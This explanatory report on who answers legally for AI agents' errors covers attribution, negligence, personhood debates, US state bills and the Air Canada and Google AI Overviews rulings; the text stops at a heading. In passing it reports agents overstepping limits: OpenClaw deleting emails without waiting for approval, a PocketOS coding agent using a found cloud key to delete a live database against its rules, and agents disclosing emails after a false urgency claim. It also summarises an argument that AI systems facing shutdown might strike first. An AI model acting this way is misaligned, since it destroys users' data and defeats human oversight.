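# AI agents as products and services under human responsibility: who answers for their errors, and which guardrails follow

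## What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds and write software, and individuals use them to sort email or book travel. Agents also make mistakes, such as misstating a returns policy, deleting files someone needed or making purchases nobody intended. Several companies and people usually contribute to an agent's actions, and lawyers, regulators and businesses disagree about which of these contributors should answer for the result and what precautions each must take.

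Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company behind the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of companies, require more: the system must be able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. Interface's *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. Software is more of an agent the vaguer the instructions it can work from, the more consequential its possible actions and the more it adapts as it works. Any figure for "companies using agents" therefore depends a good deal on the definition used.

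### One refund request, step by step

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives refund requests as one example. Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle leaks and ask for a refund.

The software around the model, which engineers call a wrapper, harness or scaffolding, first assembles a block of text. It contains the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools and the customer's message. A tool is any other program the agent can call on: here the order database, the payment service and the email system. The wrapper sends the block to the model, often on another company's computers, and the model sends text back. Say the text names the order-lookup tool and the customer's order number. The wrapper runs the lookup, adds the result to the block and sends the whole thing to the model again,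 because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. (Some agents do store notes on past exchanges, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) mentions in its summary of the CMA's position.)

On the next pass, the model's reply requests the returns policy. The task now needs some judgement, because a customer with faulty goods has different statutory rights from one who has changed their mind, and the shop's own terms may allow extra time. If the model's reply classes the kettle as faulty and names the refund tool with an amount of £40, the wrapper passes that instruction to the payment service, which sends the money. Two more calls mark the order as refunded and email the customer.

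The model produced only text, and other software, the wrapper, turned that text into a payment. Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever receives an offer or a recommendation makes the final choice about acting on it. Since the wrapper can reject any reply from the model, Burgess treats it as the focal point and holds its owner ultimately responsible. This is a theory about causes, and it does not bind any court. It also fits the refund case only if someone wrote checks into the wrapper, because a wrapper that forwards every instruction unexamined has no practical way to reject one.

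When a customer wants to return a purchase, a chatbot can explain the returns policy, but the customer still has to fill in the form. The chatbot's answer may be misleading, but no money goes astray unless a person acts on it. A fixed script can issue the refund itself, following a rule that a programmer wrote in advance: if the order is less than thirty days old and the item is not on the exclusion list, refund the price. Anyone who can read the rule can predict the next decision. But the script has no branch for a customer who writes that the kettle leaks and admits that it once fell off the counter. An agent can handle that message, but the shop can't know in advance exactly what the agent will do. Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe this shift in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*: "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means."

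### How much agents do unattended

Large companies have expanded their use of agents fastest. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 40% of those at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled for its February study, while customer service, sales and finance accounted for a few percent each.

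Of almost a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action out of context, so these figures are rough. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, although they also interrupted it more often. In February, users had to switch manual approval off themselves. By August, Anthropic had made automatic mode the default, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, so the February figures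 probably understate how much the agent now does alone.

Spending data suggest that fully autonomous work is still the exception. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at businesses' AI use in data from the payments company Ramp. Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. A reader commenting on the post reasonably objects that customers write in on weekdays, so an agent that closed every support ticket unsupervised would show the same weekly pattern. The data are therefore evidence against automated software production running through the weekend, but much weaker evidence about how closely people supervise agents on weekdays.

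*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. As an AI developer, Anthropic is about as extreme an adopter as exists. Elsewhere there are signs of caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A different mix of respondents may explain part of such a steep drop in one month.

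### The parties behind the refund

The shop's customer sees one chat window, but several organisations are behind it. Each has a different amount of control and sees a different part of what happens.

| Party | In the refund case | What it controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Makes the AI model | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use | Single requests that reach its servers, seldom the whole task |
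| Agent builder | Writes the wrapper | Basic instructions, available tools, default checks | Its own tests, and live records if the shop shares them |
| Deployer | The shop | Which tasks and accounts the agent gets, refund limits, staff review | Conversations, payments and complaints, but not how the model works inside |
| User | The customer who types the request | The wording and the facts supplied | The replies |
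| Tool or platform provider | The payment service, the order database, the cloud host | Which calls it accepts and from whom | The calls, seldom the reasons for them |
| Third party | Another customer, whose address the agent pastes into the wrong email | Nothing | Often not even that an agent was involved |

One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and agent builder for Claude Code. A company that writes its own wrapper around another company's model is both agent builder and deployer. Its staff are users if they give the agent tasks.

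The gaps in the last column matter for the rest of this report. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no reliable way to join separate requests from a business customer into one session, so a developer may process the instruction to pay £40 without knowing what led to it. The user is in an even worse position. Cheong and colleagues point out that control is spread across the model, the hidden instructions, the tools and the safety filters, none of which the user can inspect or change. Interface calls the result a "many hands" problem. An injured person may be unable to prove which contributor caused the harm, and deployers with little bargaining power often carry the legal burden. The chain grows longer when one agent passes part of a task to another company's agent.

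Under British consumer law, the CMA says, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does as it would be for an employee, even if somebody else designed or supplied the agent. The customer can therefore pursue the business, but this doesn't settle how the business, the agent builder and the developer split the cost.

### Three meanings of "agent"

In computing, an agent is a program that acts. The refund software is plainly one.

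In law, an agent is someone whom another person, the principal, has authorised to act on their behalf, as when an owner has a broker sell a house. The relationship requires the principal's instruction, the agent's consent and the principal's continuing right of control. Under United States law, according to Cheong and colleagues, the agent then owes four main duties: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In return, the principal bears the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, including mistakes. Software does not currently fit this role. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, observes that software cannot form an agreement, own property or lose a licence.

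In moral philosophy, an agent is a being that can act for reasons and deserve praise or blame. Whether a program could ever be one is still disputed. Burgess imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only much later as a responsible individual.

People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much of the argument over responsibility. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for approval, but it started deleting them anyway. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset." The program has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose, and although its answer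 reads like a moral agent's confession, the wording doesn't establish who should make good the loss.

A customer who tells an airline's booking agent to find a seat under $300 may also mistakenly feel that the software is on their side. *Agents Aren't Agents* uses this example to show that the customer is at best what agency lawyers call the third party, the person dealing with the airline. (In the table above, the same customer would be a user.) Businesses can say that "the agent decided", as though they were not responsible for a decision made by software. It is just as weak to argue that a program's promises bind nobody because nobody can blame the program. A court can hold a company to a promise without deciding what the software understood. The proposal to make AI agents legal persons draws on the same ambiguity.

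Still, the comparison with human agents has substance. Cheong and colleagues concede that agency law developed to manage these very problems of open-ended tasks, action in the world and competing demands on the same representative. But they object that its remedies depend on someone fearing a lawsuit.

### The legal terms, with a kettle

A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. The customer and the shop are legal persons, but the agent is not. The sale of the kettle was a contract, an agreement that courts will enforce, between the customer and the shop. According to the law firm Knights, a UK customer who wants to sue for breach has to sue the business, because the AI is not a party to the contract. If the agent promised a refund in the shop's name, a court must still decide whether that promise counts as the shop's, a step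 lawyers call attribution.

An injured person can bring other claims without a contract. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove both the carelessness and that it caused the harm, and judges ask whether a sensible person in the same position could have foreseen the harm. As Interface explains, what counts as reasonable changes with industry practice, research and official guidance. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability rules make manufacturers and some sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of fault. Whether an agent is a product or a service is contested.

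A scald from the leaking kettle is a personal injury, which all of these rules address extensively. When the agent wrongly refuses the refund, the customer loses £40 but is otherwise unharmed. This is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, and many legal systems restrict claims for it outside contract. Office agents mostly handle money, messages and records, so much of the harm they do is pure economic loss.

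### How agents go wrong

The simplest error is a false statement. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent keeps giving customers the wrong information about their cancellation rights. A similar error is an unwanted commitment, such as when an agent offers a refund that the shop's policy rules out or signs up for a paid service that nobody asked for. In both cases, the first legal issue is attribution, meaning whether the words or the deal count as the company's own.

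Destructive actions remove or damage something. Yue's deleted emails are a mild example, and an agent with access to a company's order database could do far worse. In such cases the emphasis moves to negligence and product liability, which concern who gave the software the power to delete and whether it should have come with a working way to stop it. Yue could not stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer.

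Unauthorised access means that an agent enters a system, or opens or shares information, without anyone's permission. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing data such as bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. Broader overstepping seems to be common. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding the authority users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. This figure comes from tests rather than real incidents, and many oversteps would do no damage. If an agent breaks into a system, criminal law may apply, but most such offences require intent on somebody's part.

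Unfair decisions are the hardest to spot because each refusal looks routine on its own. An agent that sometimes fails to apply the shop's extended returns period will refuse one customer and refund the next in the same circumstances. The refused customer can't compare the two cases because only the shop has both files. This is why the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review the exchanges regularly.

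## The case for treating agents as products and services, and the case against

The shop in the refund example chose its agent, connected it to the payment service and holds the file on every refused customer. Many lawyers, officials and technologists think these facts nearly settle who should answer for the agent's errors. In their view an agent is a product or service, so the companies that make it and put it to work are responsible for it, as they would be for a faulty boiler or a careless repair. They start from different places, but their reasons fit together as one argument:

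1. An AI agent has no assets from which to pay damages, and the threat of having to pay cannot make it more careful.
2. People and companies choose how an agent works, what it can reach and which tasks it gets.
3. Those who control a risk and profit from it can usually reduce it most cheaply.
4. If the law excused them whenever software made the decision, it would reward them for replacing accountable workers with software.

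Therefore the people and companies that make an agent and put it to work should answer for what it does.

### The reasons behind the premises

The premise about assets describes current law. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call AI systems "mere property", with no rights, no duties and therefore no direct liability. If a judge ordered the refund agent to pay £40, the order would have no effect. In *Of, For, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that if lawmakers made such software a legal person, people could run risky business in its name and leave anyone they harmed to sue an entity with no money. They concluded that the difficulty of holding such "synthetic persons" to account outweighed any moral interest that their personhood might protect.

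Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, make the fullest case that people can control AI agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they write that agents "are fundamentally software", and that engineers can restrict software in ways that no employer can restrict a person. Much of their case rests on the API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Suppose the payment service accepts refund requests only up to £50. If the agent asks for £4,000, the service rejects the request, however the model arrived at the figure. A persuasive customer might talk a human clerk into overpaying, even one who fears dismissal. Desai and Riedl therefore use the law on human agents to identify harms, and engineering to prevent them. The one gap they find is that computer science has no counterpart to an agent's duty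 of loyalty, and they want developers to train models for it. Their case supports the premise about control, but only where somebody has set the limit.

The premise about cost comes from the economics of accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent wrongly refuses 200 customers a year, at £40 each, so that customers lose £8,000. A weekly staff review of refusals would cost the shop £3,000 a year and correct three-quarters of the errors. If the shop must compensate the customers it refused, the review cuts its total cost from £8,000 to £5,000. If the customers bear the loss, the review costs the shop £3,000 and saves it nothing. The customers can't do the review themselves because they don't have the files. Desai and Riedl mention a real chief executive who ran a company's website, advertising and customer service with AI tools. When the software quoted wrong prices, the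 chief executive honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. The premise predicts this behaviour, though one case proves little.

The incentive depends on customers making claims. Few people sue over £40, and a refused customer may not know the refusal was wrong. So unless a regulator steps in, a shop can be fully responsible in law and hardly ever pay.

The last premise is that companies should answer for software as they do for the workers it replaces. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that a company is liable for inaccuracies by writers it hires and must honour contracts that its human representative signs. Excusing the same errors when software makes them would be "a massive handout to companies". Employers would have reason to use AI even where it was no better than a person, because they would save the wages and escape the liability. In 2024, a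 Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

But this comparison supports only as much liability as a company would bear for a human worker. If a careful human adviser could have made the same mistake without anyone being liable, the comparison gives no reason to hold the company liable when software makes it. Companies also generally answer for their employees' carelessness but much less often for that of independent contractors, so liability depends on which of the two the software replaces. Anyone who wants stricter rules for agents than for staff has to rely on the premise about cost.

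Supporters also disagree about who should pay. Schneier would hold whoever deploys the agent responsible. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). The legal scholar Christina Lee also worries about developers, whom she calls "shadow principals". The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of recent scholarship that includes Lee's article, gives the example of a developer that instructs a shopping agent, without the user seeing, to favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. The four premises make the people behind the software responsible, but several companies usually share the control and the profit,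 and the argument doesn't establish how to divide liability among them.

### "Only a tool"

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson criticised human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Seikouri's commentary on the speech, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that companies had claimed their systems slipped out of human control, but audit trails later showed the systems doing what people had told them to do. The remarks show how the chairman thinks about enforcement, but they are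 not law.

People who call an agent "only a tool" may be describing how it behaves, which is that it does what someone tells it to. Or they may be stating a rule that the people behind the software are liable for its errors and can't pass the blame to it. Ferguson made both claims together, but they need separate support.

Calling an agent "only a tool" sometimes misdescribes how it behaves. Seikouri recounts an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file. It used the key to delete a storage volume that held the live database, and the backups were lost too. In doing so, the agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. But the incident doesn't undermine the rule about who pays, because people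 had set up a key that could delete live data and a cloud platform that required no second confirmation, and they could have changed both. The remaining question is how PocketOS, the agent builder, the developer and the cloud company should share the loss.

The law has long held people liable for harm caused by things they do not fully control. If a dog bites someone, Mukherjee and Chang note, the injured person sues the owner or keeper, because the animal is property and cannot be a defendant. Saying that the dog ignored a command would be a weak defence.

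Describing an agent as a product can also be accurate without settling whether its maker or its user is liable. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews when users requested them. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the provider of a general-purpose product is not liable just because others might misuse it. Seikouri explains that, in Ferguson's view, a provider becomes liable when it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

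None of the four premises requires an agent to be simple, predictable or obedient, so it is risky to defend the rule by insisting that agents are tools. Sooner or later a log will show an agent plainly disobeying its instructions, and a company could then argue that its software was no longer a tool and that the rule no longer applied.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could control it and knew enough to predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict, even in principle, what it will later do. Blaming either would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for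 which nobody is responsible.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use. The refund agent doesn't, but its behaviour is still partly unpredictable, so his worry applies to it too. The worry is weaker than it looks, because the shop can predict that the agent will wrongly refuse some customers, even if it can't predict which, and testing will give it a rough idea how many. In negligence, it is generally enough that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness at all. The shop can therefore still owe the customer £40, even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for that particular refusal.

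Compensation may not be enough for more serious harms. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. Product and service rules do not close this gap, and they probably should not, because punishing a blameless engineer would also be unjust.

Mukherjee and Chang make a legal version of the objection that is harder to answer. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up several further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and did not deliberately copy anything. Contributory liability, for helping someone else's infringement, requires knowledge that the user lacked. Vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise, which the user may also have lacked.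 The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. Each defence is reasonable by itself, but together they may leave the copyright owner with nobody to sue.

Their remedy keeps liability with people. A court would treat three features of the system as evidence about the humans behind it: how it pursues goals would stand in for intent, how it predicts outcomes for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The court would then work out who contributed what. The safety test seems the most usable, since safety features come from choices that developers and deployers made. Inferring a person's intent from the way a program pursues its goal is much more awkward, because the user in the example never intended the copying.

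Agents leave a real gap in liability where a legal rule depends on what somebody meant or knew. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns in The Next Web's report that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Where a rule only decides who pays for a loss, legislators and judges can close the gap by choosing who pays.

### Why the comparison with employees breaks down

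An employer who can't watch a worker all day can pay a bonus for good work, check samples and dismiss anyone who cheats. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and its three standard solutions are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that these may not work on AI agents, because the agents make decisions that humans can't interpret and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must check back or whether it may hand work to other agents. A human hired for the job would fill many of these gaps with common sense and some fear of the consequences.

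This is a convincing objection to disciplining the software itself, and it supports the premise that liability can't make an agent careful. But companies do respond to costs, so the objection doesn't apply to disciplining them, and Kolt includes liability among the principles that should govern agents. The point about monitoring is a more serious objection. If staff can't follow what an agent does, the shop may not be the party best able to prevent its errors, and making the shop pay could shift the blame to whichever employee was supposed to be watching. The shop still has cruder options, such as capping refunds, slowing the agent down or leaving the task to people. But it can't repair a fault inside the model, which is a good reason for the developer to pay part of the cost.

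Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the comparison with human representatives further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They proposed that courts treat software as its operator's legal agent, without necessarily treating it as a legal person, so that familiar rules could attribute the software's contracts and knowledge to the operator. They also saw no conceptual bar to making software a legal person one day. The first proposal leads to much the same result as the argument above, but under agency law a principal can sometimes escape responsibility when its agent exceeds its authority. Mukherjee and Chang observe that Chopra and White had fairly predictable software in mind, such as a shopping website. When an agent invents its own methods, the company has many more chances to say that it never authorised them. Desai and Riedl object that treating software as a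 representative of humans arguably helps those who want to present it as conscious.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, whose article The Regulatory Review also summarises, would place legal duties on AI agents, again without necessarily making them legal persons. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the user's goal. As a design standard, this is compatible with human responsibility. But placing a duty on software does not compensate anyone harmed when the software breaks it, so someone else must still answer for the harm.

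Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a middle position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs, unlike hammers, act in ways that create risks for others, but that present programs, unlike employees, lack human intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. In defamation, for example, liability can depend on whether a speaker knew that a statement was false, and a program that generates a false accusation has no such knowledge. Applied literally, such rules would favour anyone who used a program in place of a person. Ayres and Balkin would have courts ask whether the conduct met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They would put the duty on the people and companies that design and deploy the program, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

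Their view keeps the rule that people are liable for agents' errors but drops the claim that agents behave like simple tools. It also explains why an agent's account of its motives, such as the confession Summer Yue received, has so little bearing on liability. The standard is vague, however, because judges must decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. An objective standard also fits civil claims for money much better than serious crimes, for which most legal systems require proof of a guilty mind before they imprison anyone.

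### Giving the agent its own money

Lawmakers could address an agent's lack of assets by giving it some. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The same resolution proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, neither of which requires a new kind of legal person.

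Companies are the obvious precedent for electronic persons, because the law lets them own property and be defendants although they have no minds. Mukherjee and Chang describe an older precedent, the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master could give an enslaved person to manage. Creditors could claim the full debt from the master if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the fund's value if the transaction merely arose from managing it. An electronic person with its own account would work in a similar way. The account would guarantee injured people some money, but it would also cap what the owner could lose. A developer that put £10,000 behind an agent capable of causing £1 million of damage would limit its liability to £10,000.

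In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They thought that the idea overrated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by robots. They also argued that a legal status modelled on natural persons might give robots human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. A status modelled on companies would, in their view, add nothing, because human beings would still have to represent and direct the robots. The European Parliament later changed course and stated in its October 2020 resolution on liability for AI that AI systems have no legal personality.

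The letter's strongest point is about companies. Courts can hold a company to its duties because directors and employees receive its correspondence, argue its case and fear for their careers. Without those people, only a bank account for paying damages would remain. Compulsory insurance could provide that money while leaving the owner liable for any damages it doesn't cover.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend AI rights for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) they consider future systems that are as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. If humans may switch off or alter such a system at will, it has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect this have a reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.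 They propose giving these systems a few rights, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. Humans and AI systems could then make small trades, and either side would lose the benefit of later trades by attacking. Their later *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025) makes an economic case. Desai and Riedl summarise that paper as arguing for treating such software as humans, which suggests a longer list of rights than the earlier paper proposes.

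Salib and Goldstein accept that a system without property has nothing to lose, and propose letting it own property. This would work only if the system had stable goals that money could serve. The refund agent doesn't meet that condition. The shop can run a thousand copies of it or replace it overnight, and it would be hard to say which copy owned the account or would be worse off without the money. If systems with lasting goals of their own come into use, the premise that liability can't influence them may become false. Even then, letting such a system own property would not require releasing its maker from liability, and the premises about control and profit would still apply to the maker.

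### State laws against AI personhood

By contrast, at least four U.S. states now have laws that deny AI legal personhood, and others have considered similar bills.

| State | Measure | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Enacted 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
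| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; no enactment on record by June |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Pending in June 2026 |

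The Idaho entry comes from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, and the Tennessee entry comes from FastDemocracy, a legislation-tracking site. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the Oklahoma bill's last action as 21 April. Most of the remaining entries come from *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a critical essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem.

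The sponsors give mixed reasons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites a company that appointed a robot as chief executive and candidates who tried to run chatbots for public office. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Maynard also wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", so liability was at least part of his motive. Rost writes that Washington's bill, which lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather, was a response to a local vote that gave a river legal rights.

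Rost objects that the laws contain no expiry date and no procedure for scientific review, even though researchers disagree about whether future systems could have inner experience. This is a fair criticism of the Ohio and Missouri bills, which make declarations about sentience. It is weaker against a law that only defines "person", because companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they are conscious. Rost accepts the concern about liability and suggests addressing it with a ban that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it.

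The bans do less about liability than their sponsors suggest. A statute like Idaho's stops a company from presenting its software as the responsible party, but it doesn't settle whether an injured customer should sue the shop, the agent builder or the developer. Ohio's bill goes further. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would stop AI systems from owning property or bearing liability, require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety in design, and make users liable. If "users" included the customer who typed a refund request, the bill would burden someone with almost no control over the agent. Rejecting software as a scapegoat is simpler, and courts may not need a statute to do it, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case did so without one.

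## When a company is bound by what its agent says and agrees to

Suppose the shop's refund agent writes to the customer, "We will send you £40 today." To decide whether the shop owes the money, a judge first asks on whose behalf the software was running. It was running on the shop's behalf, because the shop put the agent on its website and uses it to deal with customers. The judge therefore treats the message as the shop's own, as though a clerk had typed it. This is called attribution, and it works the same way whether the agent states a fact, makes a promise or accepts an order.

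Even when an agent's words are attributed to the company, the judge still has to apply the ordinary rules on contracts or false statements. The company may owe nothing if, for example, the message was too vague to be a promise or the customer never relied on it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada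 refused. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. This defence would have been weak even if an employee had given the advice. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what the airline's argument implied about the chatbot, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

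Besides establishing that the chatbot's statements were attributable to Air Canada, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Rivers found that a company selling a service to a consumer must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada had not. The airline pointed to the correct page but didn't explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot or have to check one against the other. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing the fare would be full price, so the false answer caused the loss.

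Damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Rivers put this at C$650.88 and added $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly short-changed.)

The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today says it did not come from a court, and Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. The airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. The finding of carelessness therefore had little evidence behind it, and a company with good testing records might have contested it. The reasoning for attributing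 the chatbot's statements to the airline is stronger. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the case as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### Google's AI Overviews

A German court has since reached a similar result against a much better prepared defendant, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. AI Overviews are not agents because they take no actions, but a false statement by an agent would raise the same issue.

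In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The resulting overview began with "yes", accused the publisher of luring customers into hidden subscriptions, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced much the same text. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted them an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop repeating the claims. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000.

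Google said that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts hold search engines liable for such material only after somebody alerts them to an obvious violation. The judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the summary against its sources without contacting their authors. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have no one to sue over the invented claims. For similar reasons the court denied Google the exemption that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

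Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement remains false even if readers can check it, as German courts have long held for newspaper headlines. It added that the overviews would be far less useful if users had to check every link.

Finally, Google argued that the text had changed and no longer appeared. That might have satisfied the court if Google had signed a binding promise not to repeat the claims, but it hadn't, and it couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. Any company whose agent generates new text for every customer has the same difficulty ruling out a repeat.

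Unlike Moffatt, the publishers did not have to prove carelessness under the German rule, but they received an order rather than compensation. They also lost on two of the statements. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check arose only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

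The ruling comes from a court of first instance and may be overturned. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in mid-June that it intended to appeal, and a news report from the same month, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, said the decision was not yet final. Google still maintains that the overviews "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

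### Contracts that no person reviewed

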